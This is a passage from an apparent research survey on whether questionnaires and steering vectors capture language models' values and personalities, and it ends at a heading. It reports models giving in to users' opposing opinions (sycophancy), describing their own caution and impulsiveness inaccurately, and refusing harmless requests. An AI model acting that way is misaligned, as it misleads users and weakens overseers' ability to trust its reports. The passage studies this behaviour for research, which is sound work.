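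Larger models still have this problem. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas. A model that answers "yes" to "do you approve?" should answer "no" to "do you oppose?". If it says "no" to both, the cause could be a bias toward the word "no", a bias toward its place in the list, or a reluctance to endorse whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these separately, partly by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B".

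Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias. It was 91 percentage points less likely to choose a course of action when choosing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". Of those points, 70 came from the answer word and 21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna had a gap of only 8 points on the same test, but with neutral labels it showed a 42-point bias towards endorsing whatever the question proposed. The words "yes" and "no" had apparently hidden this bias by pulling its answers the other way.

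The same models were much steadier when they rated how acceptable each action was. Across 24 versions of the rating question, the typical spread was 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the models kept the dilemmas in nearly the same order. Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify them, and these decisions correlated at 0.87 with the ratings. At least for these dilemmas, the models have a stable judgement even though their yes-or-no answers are erratic.

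Huang's explanation is that the format matters most when a model is close to undecided. Let θ be its preference for an action, *m* the pull of the format and *s* how gradually preferences turn into verdicts. The probability of choosing the action under two opposite formats is then

p<sub>±</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ ± m)/s</sup>)

With *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3, an undecided model (θ = 0) chooses the action 66 per cent of the time in one format and 34 per cent in the other. A model with a strong preference (θ = 0.9) chooses it 98 per cent of the time in the first format and 91 per cent in the second. The format's pull is the same in both cases, but it changes the percentages less when the preference is strong.

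### Models that swing and resist

A fixed preference can look unstable on close questions and rigid on others. Zhang and colleagues call this combination "swing" and "rigidity". They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each predict a tweet's emoji five times at a low temperature. More than half of the queries produced inconsistent answers. When the models repeated an answer, it was often wrong, and Zhang and colleagues infer a stable internal preference that is hard to correct.

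The emoji test only weakly supports that conclusion, because nobody corrected the models during it and guessing a stranger's emoji is not a value judgement. The paper's larger experiment is more relevant. It placed survey questions in 625 situations that varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and hierarchy. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly changed. The scores shifted in a regular way with the situations, which suggests a response to context rather than noise. In 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of the people in any country.

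Their evidence on correction is mixed. In two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B, a prompt alone changed most of the ten values. One prompt raised Qwen's power score from 0.44 to 0.85. Tradition was harder to change in both models. So particular values can be hard to correct in these models, but the results don't support a general resistance to correction.

### When the ranking holds and the scores do not

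Several studies report value profiles that barely change. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models a 40-item version of Schwartz's portraits in English and Chinese, and each model's two profiles correlated at 0.954 or higher. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), the correlation between a model's profiles on two datasets averaged 0.87 across 17 models, although it was only 0.19 for one early Mistral model. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) asked 11 models to rank six themes by importance to their own functioning, 20 times each, and every model put agency last every time. Because the prompt never changed, this last result rules out chance but not an effect of wording.

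Scores can correlate highly across wordings even when their values change a lot and their order changes too. Here are invented scores for one model under three wordings.

| Value | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Universalism | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Self-direction | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Security | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Power | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

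Every score drops by a point from A to B, but the order stays the same and the correlation is 1. The top four values reverse order from A to C, but the correlation is still 0.94 because power scores so far below the rest that it dominates the calculation. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps, is 0. Near-perfect correlations between two languages therefore show that a model scores power far below the other values in both, but may show little about how it orders those other values.

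Rewording also changes the scores themselves. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, rewording the questionnaire produced a standard deviation of 9.3 per cent of the average score, or about 0.4 points on a score of 4. Decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5 per cent. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) also found that most older models' answers stayed highly correlated after the options were reordered, but their absolute cultural scores shifted noticeably.

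Larger changes in how models are asked can also change the ranking. *STONIC* (2026) compares Schwartz's ten values under four methods. Universalism comes second under one method and ninth under another, and the two rankings correlate at 0.15. The methods covered different numbers of models, from 14 to 34, which may account for some of the change.

In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), the model Mixtral played fictional characters through simulated conversations. Each character's values stayed in a stable order, but how the characters ranked against each other on a given value did not stay stable. Factor analysis and Schwartz's map depend on these differences between characters, so their results can be unreliable even when each character's priorities are stable.

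### Are people swayed just as much?

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that wording affects people's answers too. In a 1941 American experiment, Donald Rugg found that 62 per cent of respondents would not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent would forbid them, a 16-point gap between two ways of asking the same thing.

On Huang's similar test, GPT-5.6-Luna had a gap of 8 points, which is smaller than the human gap, while Sonnet 4.5 had a far larger gap of 91 points. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's gap by about 70 points, to roughly the human level. The comparison is loose because Rugg asked one question and Huang used many dilemmas, but it suggests that the reply holds for some models and fails badly for others.

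*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how models and 490 participants responded to moral dilemmas. All the models except GPT-4o leaned towards "no" however the question was phrased, while the participants did not. Both people and models preferred inaction to action, but the models' preference was stronger. The researchers suspect that post-training is the cause, according to 404 Media.

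Other comparisons point the same way, though they involve older models or give less detail. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), nine models reacted to changes that do not significantly affect people. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that personality scores fluctuate more in models than in people when the test is repeated.

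Even where the effects are equally large, they can do more harm in comparisons between models. A wording that moves every respondent's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. But Huang found that on the yes-or-no test, the Claude models with a sizeable position bias leaned towards the last option, while the Gemini models leaned towards the first. A single version of the question would therefore give the two families different scores even if they had identical views.

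### What averaging repairs

Averaging over many prompts reduces errors that point in different directions. If the errors of *k* wordings are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of √*k*, so ten wordings would reduce the average wording noise in Nguyen and Ahmad's study from 0.47 to 0.15 of the spread between models. Showing the options in reverse half the time cancels a preference for the first or last place. Labels also need to be varied, because Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's judgement. Instructions can't replace these steps. Brucks and Toubia (2025) found in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* that telling a model the order and labels were random did not reduce either bias.

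Rewording a question does not remove errors that every version shares. Reordering "yes" and "no" would not have exposed GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to endorse the proposal, and adding more paraphrases does not correct a habit of giving the approved answer.

Averaging a model's answers over different option orders sometimes leaves little preference for any option. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that 43 models favoured options labelled "A", and that their answers approached an even split when the order was randomised. The questions came from a US census survey about matters such as households and work, on which a model has no facts of its own to report, so the result may not carry over to values. But any average can hide the difference between a model that always picks the first of two options and one that is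 indifferent between them. Both average 50 per cent, and only their answers to each version of the question tell them apart.

Averaging also cannot recover an answer that the format leaves out. An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues compared every pair of 11 countries in both orders and averaged three runs. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, it chose that every time. The forced choices may have magnified a slight leaning, or post-training may have taught the model to give the neutral answer. Testing more paraphrases of either question would not show which explanation is correct.

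## Do a model's scores predict what it does?

A model's questionnaire scores, even when stable, mostly don't predict how it behaves in other tasks. This is stronger evidence against the questionnaires than against the taxonomies, because questions written specifically for language models fail in much the same way. Questions about one particular behaviour predict it better, but partly because the model's answers are still in its context when it acts.

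### Personality scores and four tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 post-trained models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and sticking to goals. The models ranged from a small version of Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each then did four tasks adapted from experiments on people:

- In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earned rewards and bad ones brought penalties.
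- To measure implicit bias, the model matched terms for two social groups, such as typically white and typically black names, with words such as "good" and "bad".
- To measure honesty, the model answered factual questions, stated its confidence, and stated it again on reviewing the answer. One score compared confidence with accuracy, and another compared the two confidence ratings.
- To measure sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score was how often it switched to the user's side.

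For most combinations of trait and task, research on people suggests whether a higher trait score should go with more or less of the behaviour being tested. More self-regulated people usually take fewer risks, for example, and more agreeable people conform more. Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times, varying the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They then checked whether higher scores went with more or less of each behaviour.

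About 24 per cent of the links were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Across all the links, significant or not, GPT-4o matched the human direction 68 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 per cent, but only Qwen3-235B, at 82 per cent, was clearly above chance.

The result is unlikely to be due to noise hiding weak effects. If a trait correlated at 0.20 with a behaviour, an estimate from 27 independent runs would have the right sign about 84 per cent of the time, or somewhat less often with six traits in the same regression. A better objection is that the human predictions describe differences between people, while these estimates describe how one model varies from run to run. As with the typists, the two need not match. The study is therefore weaker evidence on whether a model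 that scores as more agreeable than other models is also more sycophantic.

A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the trait on purpose. Han and colleagues used three styles of persona prompt to tell the models to be agreeable, then tried to work out from the results which runs had the persona. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had the persona by roughly 40 to 80, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 0.95 to 1.4. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise raised the questionnaire score but had no reliable effect on the card game.

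Post-training seems to make models' self-descriptions more orderly. In post-trained models, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness and fell with neuroticism, much as it does in people. Only the links with conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliable in the matching base models. A questionnaire can therefore produce an orderly, human-looking pattern of traits that doesn't help predict behaviour.

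### From self-description to advice

Agreeableness is not closely related to what a moral dilemma tests. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, matched questions to behaviour much more closely. They took statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation that upset people should do so.

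A language model wrote 16 dilemmas for each of 155 such statements. In each dilemma, a user asks for help choosing between two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. After three people checked every dilemma, 2,262 remained, and ten people chose the better action in each. The 25 models tested replied in their own words but had to recommend one action. Another model then matched each reply to an action.

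In one dilemma, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human raters preferred waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking the trip.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-ratings with their advice, using only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 per cent of raters agreed, so that an obviously right answer would not hide a model's own leaning. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the scale on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-ratings also often failed to predict how models ranked against each other in their advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with more advice that fit the statement, and for several traits it went with less.

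The result for impulsiveness is weaker evidence than it seems. A score at the midpoint of a rating scale doesn't imply that a model will give impulsive advice 50 per cent of the time, and even a cautious adviser might pick the impulsive option half the time in dilemmas that divide people. The failure to predict rankings is more serious, but the paper shows it in graphs without an overall correlation. The human raters chose actions but didn't rate themselves, so there is no way to compare this failure with how well people's self-ratings would have predicted their own choices.

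There was also little variation to predict. Where human raters split evenly, repeated answers from one model still agreed more than 90 per cent of the time on average. Single answers from ten models agreed at least 83 per cent of the time. If most models give the same advice, even accurate self-reports will correlate weakly with it.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) also report substantial mismatches between models' stated values and their actions in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. The mismatch varied a good deal between models and situations. The study covers 14,800 actions across 12 cultures and 11 social topics.

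### Stated values and Reddit dilemmas

*Knowing But Not Doing* makes the same comparison for Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote one action per value for each of 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. The researchers arranged the actions into 15,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, each expressing a different value. Ten models and 47 Americans answered the questions and the 40-item version of Schwartz's portraits, though each American saw only a little over 100 of the dilemmas.

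For each group, the researchers compared the average value profile from the questionnaire with the average profile of choices.

| Profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| People's questionnaire and people's choices | 0.41 |
| Models' questionnaire and models' choices | 0.32 |
| People's and models' questionnaires | 0.91 |
| People's and models' choices | 0.99 |

On this evidence, the gap isn't unique to machines. The difference between 0.41 and 0.32 means little, because each profile contains only ten values. If those values are treated as independent data points, the 95 per cent interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79.

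The last row is puzzling because the average person chose almost exactly as the models did, even though individual people differed widely. Correlations between pairs of participants were as low as −0.79, while any two models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00. The most likely reason for the match is that some options are better advice. For example, one parent in the dataset is upset that her ex-partner is taking their son to his new girlfriend's house for a bouncy castle. The options are to insist on being consulted, to propose a meeting about the co-parenting agreement, to focus on the boy's fun, and to remind the ex-partner of family traditions. Someone who values tradition might still choose the meeting because it seems like better advice.

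If the actions written to represent power or tradition are usually worse advice, respondents will tend to reject them regardless of their own values. Averaging people's choices removes their individual priorities and leaves the general appeal of each option, which the models' choices also seem to follow. The low correlation of 0.32 may therefore reflect how the actions were written as much as any gap between values and behavior.

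The models understood Schwartz's values, so ignorance of what the values mean cannot explain the gap. When asked which action best fitted a named value, four of the models were right 88.7 per cent of the time on average. Two human experts averaged 91.3 per cent on a sample of 50 questions. The models' accuracy fell when they had to act as a person who held the value, but by no more than 6.6 percentage points for any value.

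### Wrong categories or uninformative answers?

A weak link between scores and behaviour has at least two possible explanations. The human categories may be wrong for models, so that a model has no agreeableness, for example, to measure. Or the categories may be fine, but the model's answers about itself may be uninformative.

One correlation can't separate them. If a trait influences both the answers and the behaviour, and nothing else connects the two, their correlation is

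r = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the trait's correlation with the answers and *b* its correlation with the behaviour. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5. The trait matters a good deal, but the questionnaire barely measures it, and the result is 0.10. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.125, the questionnaire works well and the trait hardly matters. The result is again 0.10.

Juan Manuel Contreras tries to separate the explanations in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by changing the categories and keeping the self-report. He wrote 300 items about things language models do that human questionnaires don't ask about, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The items describe habits instead of feelings, for example, "I state things plainly without qualifying language." Models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

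Factor analysis of the answers to the 240 plain statements among the 300 items produced five factors. When Contreras split the runs in half, the factors were almost the same in each half (congruence coefficients of at least 0.957), and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor. Confirmatory factor analysis showed a poor fit (CFI of 0.65), so the case for the factors rests on their replication.

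He then gave the models 20 everyday requests, collected 2,500 replies, and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. Three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated every reply except those from their own developer's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | What a high scorer claims to do | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges | Highest possible value for self-report and human ratings |
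|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to and engage with the user | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Deference | Stay in scope and withhold judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boldness | Be original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.51 | |

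People and AI judges largely agree about how the models behave, which suggests that the models differ in their behaviour. The models' self-descriptions barely correlate with those differences. The mean correlation is 0.09 (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.18), and even the top of that interval is just below the 0.19 typical in research on differences between people. Each model's rating is also an average over several replies, which should have made the correlation larger.

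### How high could the correlation have gone?

The last column of the table allows for the noise in the human ratings. Two people often disagree about whether a reply is wordy, and a questionnaire can't predict a disagreement between raters. Contreras estimated the noise by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two halves and checking how well the halves agreed. For verbosity, the reliability came out at only 0.31. The highest correlation one can expect between two noisy measures is

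r<sub>max</sub> = √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

Models describe their own verbosity almost identically in both halves of the runs, so the reliability of self-report is close to 1. The ceiling on the correlation is therefore about √0.31, or 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is about 71 per cent of that ceiling, so self-report appears to predict verbosity well.

The figure is very uncertain, though. The 95 per cent interval around 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the data are too imprecise to support the correction. A study would need about 50 models to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40.

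The verbosity score does not predict length either. It correlates at only 0.12 with the number of words a model writes, while the human ratings correlate with word count at 0.44 and the AI judges' ratings at 0.87. The verbosity score's highest correlation is with how often a model offers further help (0.35). Models that describe themselves as wordy may add more unrequested extras without writing longer replies.

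Guardedness is the more informative case because people rated it most reliably. The correlation between models' self-ratings and people's ratings is −0.14, against a ceiling of 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little below average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above. Contreras suggests that developers care more about caution than about length, so post-training may teach models how to talk about caution whether or not they are cautious.

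These results show that borrowed human vocabulary isn't the whole problem. They don't show that the human categories fit models, since the questionnaire and the taxonomy could both be poor. Contreras's factors also have a weakness, because they came from correlations among models' self-descriptions. If those self-descriptions don't match behaviour, the factors may accurately describe how models talk about themselves but not what they do. The agreement between people and AI judges resolves this concern for four of the factors, but not for deference, where the agreement is weak and nearly every model rejected the description.

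The form of the questions may matter too. The other 60 items covered the same themes as the plain statements, but each described a scenario with four possible responses. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −0.07).

Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference is barely significant, and he treats it as suggestive. If it holds up, researchers who check self-reports only against AI judges could find a link that human observers would not see.

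### Questions about one behaviour

Broad traits also predict single acts poorly in people, so perhaps researchers have been asking models the wrong sort of question. Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the team behind *The Personality Illusion*, explore this idea in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They use the psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior, which focuses on one specific act. According to the theory, people's attitude to the act, the pressure they feel from others, and how much control they think they have shape their intention, which then leads to the act.

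A Big Five questionnaire might include an item on whether the respondent is cautious. The corresponding item here is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

Eleven models answered such questions and then did the same four tasks as before, all in one conversation and without being told to be consistent. On risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, the average correlation was 0.40, close to the human figure. Under the same conditions, the best Big Five traits reached 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and Big Five trait, only three showed a significant correlation, and two of those were in the opposite direction from the one expected.

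The comparison with people is loose, again because these correlations come from varying one model's settings. The correlations also depend on how Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the data. Each set of questions came in two opposed versions. For sycophancy, one version was about using independent judgement and the other was about deferring when uncertain. They scored behaviour by how well it fitted the version the model had answered, then combined both versions in one correlation.

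A model might rate independence 5 out of 5 and deference 2, and never change its answers under pressure. Its behaviour would then fit independence perfectly (1) and deference not at all (0). Across 27 settings, pairing each rating with its fit would give 54 data points, 27 copies of (5, 1) and 27 of (2, 0). The correlation would be exactly 1, even though the model's ratings and behaviour were the same in every setting. The ratings do match the behaviour, but the 54 points together show only that one fact about the model.

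A stricter check is whether settings with a larger gap in endorsement between the two versions also have a larger gap in behaviour. Under this check, the link for risk-taking rose from 0.22 to 0.46, while the link for sycophancy disappeared. The check doesn't work for honesty because its two versions concern well-calibrated confidence and stable confidence, which aren't opposites.

### Common cause or priming

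A model's answers and actions can be linked in two ways. In the common-cause account, something stable in the model shapes both, as when a shopper who dislikes sweets tells an interviewer so and also doesn't buy any. In the priming account, giving the answer changes the action, as when a shopper with no particular view on sweets tells the interviewer that she avoids them, and ten minutes later walks past them because of what she said.

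Only a common cause would count as a motivation, because it would influence what the model does whether or not anyone had given it the questionnaire. Researchers can test for one by giving the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The model then can't see its answers when it does the task, so they can't prime it.

Kocielnik and colleagues did this, and the table shows their results. The last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in one arrangement and its behaviour in the other.

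| Task | Scores and behaviour, same conversation | Scores and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Sycophancy is a clear case of priming. After answering questions about independent judgement, several models almost never gave in to the user. Without those questions in the conversation, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave in most of the time. A developer who asked a model about sycophancy and then tested it in the same conversation could therefore mistake a temporary effect of the questions for the model's usual behaviour.

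The honesty link mostly survives, so it is the best candidate for a common cause, although the stricter check is not available for honesty. Even a link that survives may not come from the model alone, because the separate conversations still shared a system prompt and a temperature setting. A system prompt that makes a model more careful, for example, could affect both its answers and its conduct.

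The link for implicit bias also survives, but in reverse. Models that endorse unbiased sorting produce more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it. The pooling could explain the result more simply. Suppose a model endorses unbiased sorting, rejects quick intuitive sorting, and makes stereotyped associations every time. Its behaviour then fits the version it rejects and not the one it endorses, which gives a correlation of −1 without any effort at suppression. The nearly fixed behaviour in the last column fits this account, and on the stricter check the link turns weakly positive (0.16). Training may have taught models to endorse fairness without removing the associations they learned from text. Similarly, the models with the least prejudiced test scores tended to show more bias in practical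 tasks.

Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall link between scores and behavior when the conversations were separate. For Qwen3-235B, the one model that had matched human directions in *The Personality Illusion*, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 detailed personas, in case changing the temperature and system prompt had produced too little variety to reveal a common cause. Self-descriptions became more varied in half of the combinations of model and task, and more consistent between conversations in three quarters of them. The personas did not restore the link between self-descriptions and behaviour, which moved from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. A company that gives its assistant a distinctive persona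 may therefore change how the assistant describes itself without much changing how it acts.

### What the gap means for the taxonomies

A Big Five score's failure to predict behaviour doesn't show that models have no Big Five traits. In Contreras's results, self-report failed on caution, even though people and AI judges could both see real differences between models. It could fail just as easily on a human trait that a model did have.

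The better performance of specific questions doesn't count much against the Big Five either. The specific questions did best when they stayed in the conversation, where a question about flipping cards carefully is a much more obvious prompt to do so than a question about being talkative. For sycophancy, priming explains the whole advantage. Honesty is the exception, because the specific questions still reached 0.53 in separate conversations while the Big Five stayed near zero. On that task, a narrow category seems to capture something that the broad traits miss.

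The gap does undermine treating a model's scores on a values or personality test as a description of how it will act. None of the evidence above supports doing this for the Big Five, and the evidence for Schwartz's values is weak. Kocielnik and colleagues think questionnaires might still help people choose between models, because models with higher scores tended to show more of the matching behaviour on average. But that comparison covered only 11 models, and Contreras found little sign of the same pattern in 25.

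*Knowing But Not Doing* found that assistants make nearly identical choices, which raises a problem unrelated to self-report. If assistants hardly differ in the advice they give, five dimensions of difference can't describe much about them, even if they describe people well. This is less of a problem for Schwartz's theory, because identical assistants could still all trade power against universalism in the way he predicts.

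Researchers can test both theories without asking models about themselves. If models that give impulsive advice about money also give it about careers and quarrels, that would show that impulsiveness is a consistent trait of their behaviour. If the circle describes models, those that often choose actions expressing power should also favour achievement and avoid universalism. The Reddit dilemmas can't settle this as they stand, because the models all chose alike. A useful set would keep only the dilemmas on which models disagree and use options that people find equally sensible as advice.

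## Is the human value structure represented inside the model, and does it act there?

Language models contain a rough version of Schwartz's circle of values. It appears in how their internal activity changes with the value a text expresses, and pushing the activity in those same directions changes the models' answers. Most of this evidence would look the same if the models merely knew how people's values relate. The best evidence that the directions also affect what a model does covers only power and benevolence.

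### From contrasting answers to a steering vector

Each layer of a model represents every word or word fragment in a text as a list of numbers, called the layer's activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the list has 3,584 numbers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activity to strengthen a tendency.

The simplest way to get one is to collect questions with two answers each, one that expresses a value and one that doesn't. Researchers run the model on both answers, record the activity at one layer, and average the differences:

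v = (1/*n*) Σ [a(question *i*, value answer) − a(question *i*, other answer)]

Here is an invented case with two questions and only three numbers per list.

| | Value answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should cities ban cars? | (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) | (1.0, 0.7, 1.0) | (1.0, −0.2, 0) |
| Should zoos close? | (0.6, 1.4, 3.0) | (0.0, 1.0, 3.0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| Average | | | (0.8, 0.1, 0) |

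The third number depends on the subject of the question, so it is the same for both answers and cancels out. The remaining difference is mostly an increase in the first number, which the two value answers share. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the average, called the strength, to the model's activity while it answers a new question. With a strength of 2, an activity of (0.5, 1.0, 2.0) becomes (2.1, 1.2, 2.0). If the strength is too high, the quality of the answers falls.

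### Twenty values at 18 degrees

If a model organises values as Schwartz does, the vectors for neighbouring values should point in similar directions and those for opposing values in opposite directions. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Geometry* with Schwartz's nineteen values plus objectivity. Most of their material came from arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values expressed. They turned each argument's conclusion into a question, used its premise as the answer expressing the value, and had a language model write a neutral answer. They used 200 such pairs of answers for each value.

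Twenty values spaced evenly around a circle are 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values *k* steps apart is cos(18° × *k*).

| Steps apart | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted similarity | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.81 | −1 |

Abootorabi and colleagues measured the similarity of two values as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Before computing the cosines, they subtracted the average of all twenty vectors to remove whatever the value answers have in common. They then checked whether the 190 pairs of values came in the predicted order of similarity. The table gives the rank correlations.

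| Source of the vectors | Qwen3.5 9B, base | Qwen3.5 9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activity on value answers | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Averaged differences | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Averaged differences between sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Optimised for behaviour (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

The sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Averaging the differences between these components gave the best match in the Qwen models.

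The methods in the last row search for any vector that makes the model choose the value answer, regardless of how the model represents that value. Many different vectors can do this. In the Qwen base model, these methods raised the share of value answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 and 11.7 points from averaging. A vector can therefore change a model's answers on one value without reflecting how that value relates to the others.

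The match also improved with size. With averaged differences, it rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the 9-billion one. But general ability doesn't guarantee a better match, since the much larger Gemma 4 31B reached only 0.38. Small gaps between models may mean little, because Abootorabi and colleagues report 0.50 in one comparison and 0.37 in another for averaged differences in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B.

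The weaker match after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, is expected if the model learned the circle from human text and post-training partly displaced it. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and the circle became fainter without disappearing.

### What a correlation of 0.51 requires

A model could reach a rank correlation of 0.51 with Schwartz's circle without representing any opposition between values. If it only blurred each value with those near it, pairs one step apart would be the most similar, pairs two steps apart would come next, and the other 150 pairs would be in random order. The expected correlation would still be about 0.51.

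The data could produce such blurring, because the collection's 9,324 arguments yielded 25,517 examples, so the average argument appears under nearly three values. If crowdworkers often gave the same argument two neighbouring labels, the vectors for those labels will be similar regardless of how the model represents the values.

Abootorabi and colleagues checked this with a new sample that favored arguments with a single label, which made up about half of it. In the Qwen base model, the match fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse features and from 0.46 to 0.32 for averaged differences. In Llama, the match for averaged differences fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. The match for raw activity fell too, so the different mix of arguments may explain part of the drop. Paraphrasing every question and answer made much less difference, which is evidence that the pattern doesn't come from the exact wording.

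### Does steering one value move the others?

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered a model towards each value in turn and tested it on the other nineteen. In each test question, the model chose between an answer that expressed the tested value and a neutral one. This gave 380 effects of one value on another.

Some vectors are stronger than others, and some values are easier to raise, so the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and the average effect on each tested value. After this adjustment, "lowering" a value can mean raising it less than average. Suppose steering towards achievement makes the model choose power answers 12 points more often and benevolence answers 4 points more often, and the average increase over all values is 8. If all values are equally easy to raise, the adjusted effect is +4 for power and −4 for benevolence, even though the model chose benevolence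 answers more often than before.

With that qualification, the effects followed the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues averaged the effects at each distance around the circle and scored how consistently the averages fell from neighbouring to opposite values. A score of 1 means they fell at every step. Vectors built from differences in activity scored 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. Vectors optimised for behaviour scored 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama. Blurring between values one or two steps apart would alone score about 0.49 on average, so the highest scores require an order that extends further around the circle.

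The researchers conclude that vectors whose geometry better matches the circle also have more predictable side effects. Across 14 combinations of method and model, this match correlated at 0.84 with their main measure of side effects. But the gain on the steered value correlated with that measure at 0.78, so much of the pattern may come from some vectors being stronger. The gap between the two correlations was larger on a measure based only on the order of the effects.

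The test for moral foundations is much coarser, because the theory doesn't specify an angle between each pair. Abootorabi and colleagues compared vectors within and between two families, one containing care and equality and the other proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. In both models, vectors made from averaged differences were more similar within families than between them, by about 0.10, compared with less than 0.002 for raw activity. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but there are only 15 ways to divide six foundations into a group of two and a group of four, so even if the predicted division fit best, that would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

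### Values with and without a prompt

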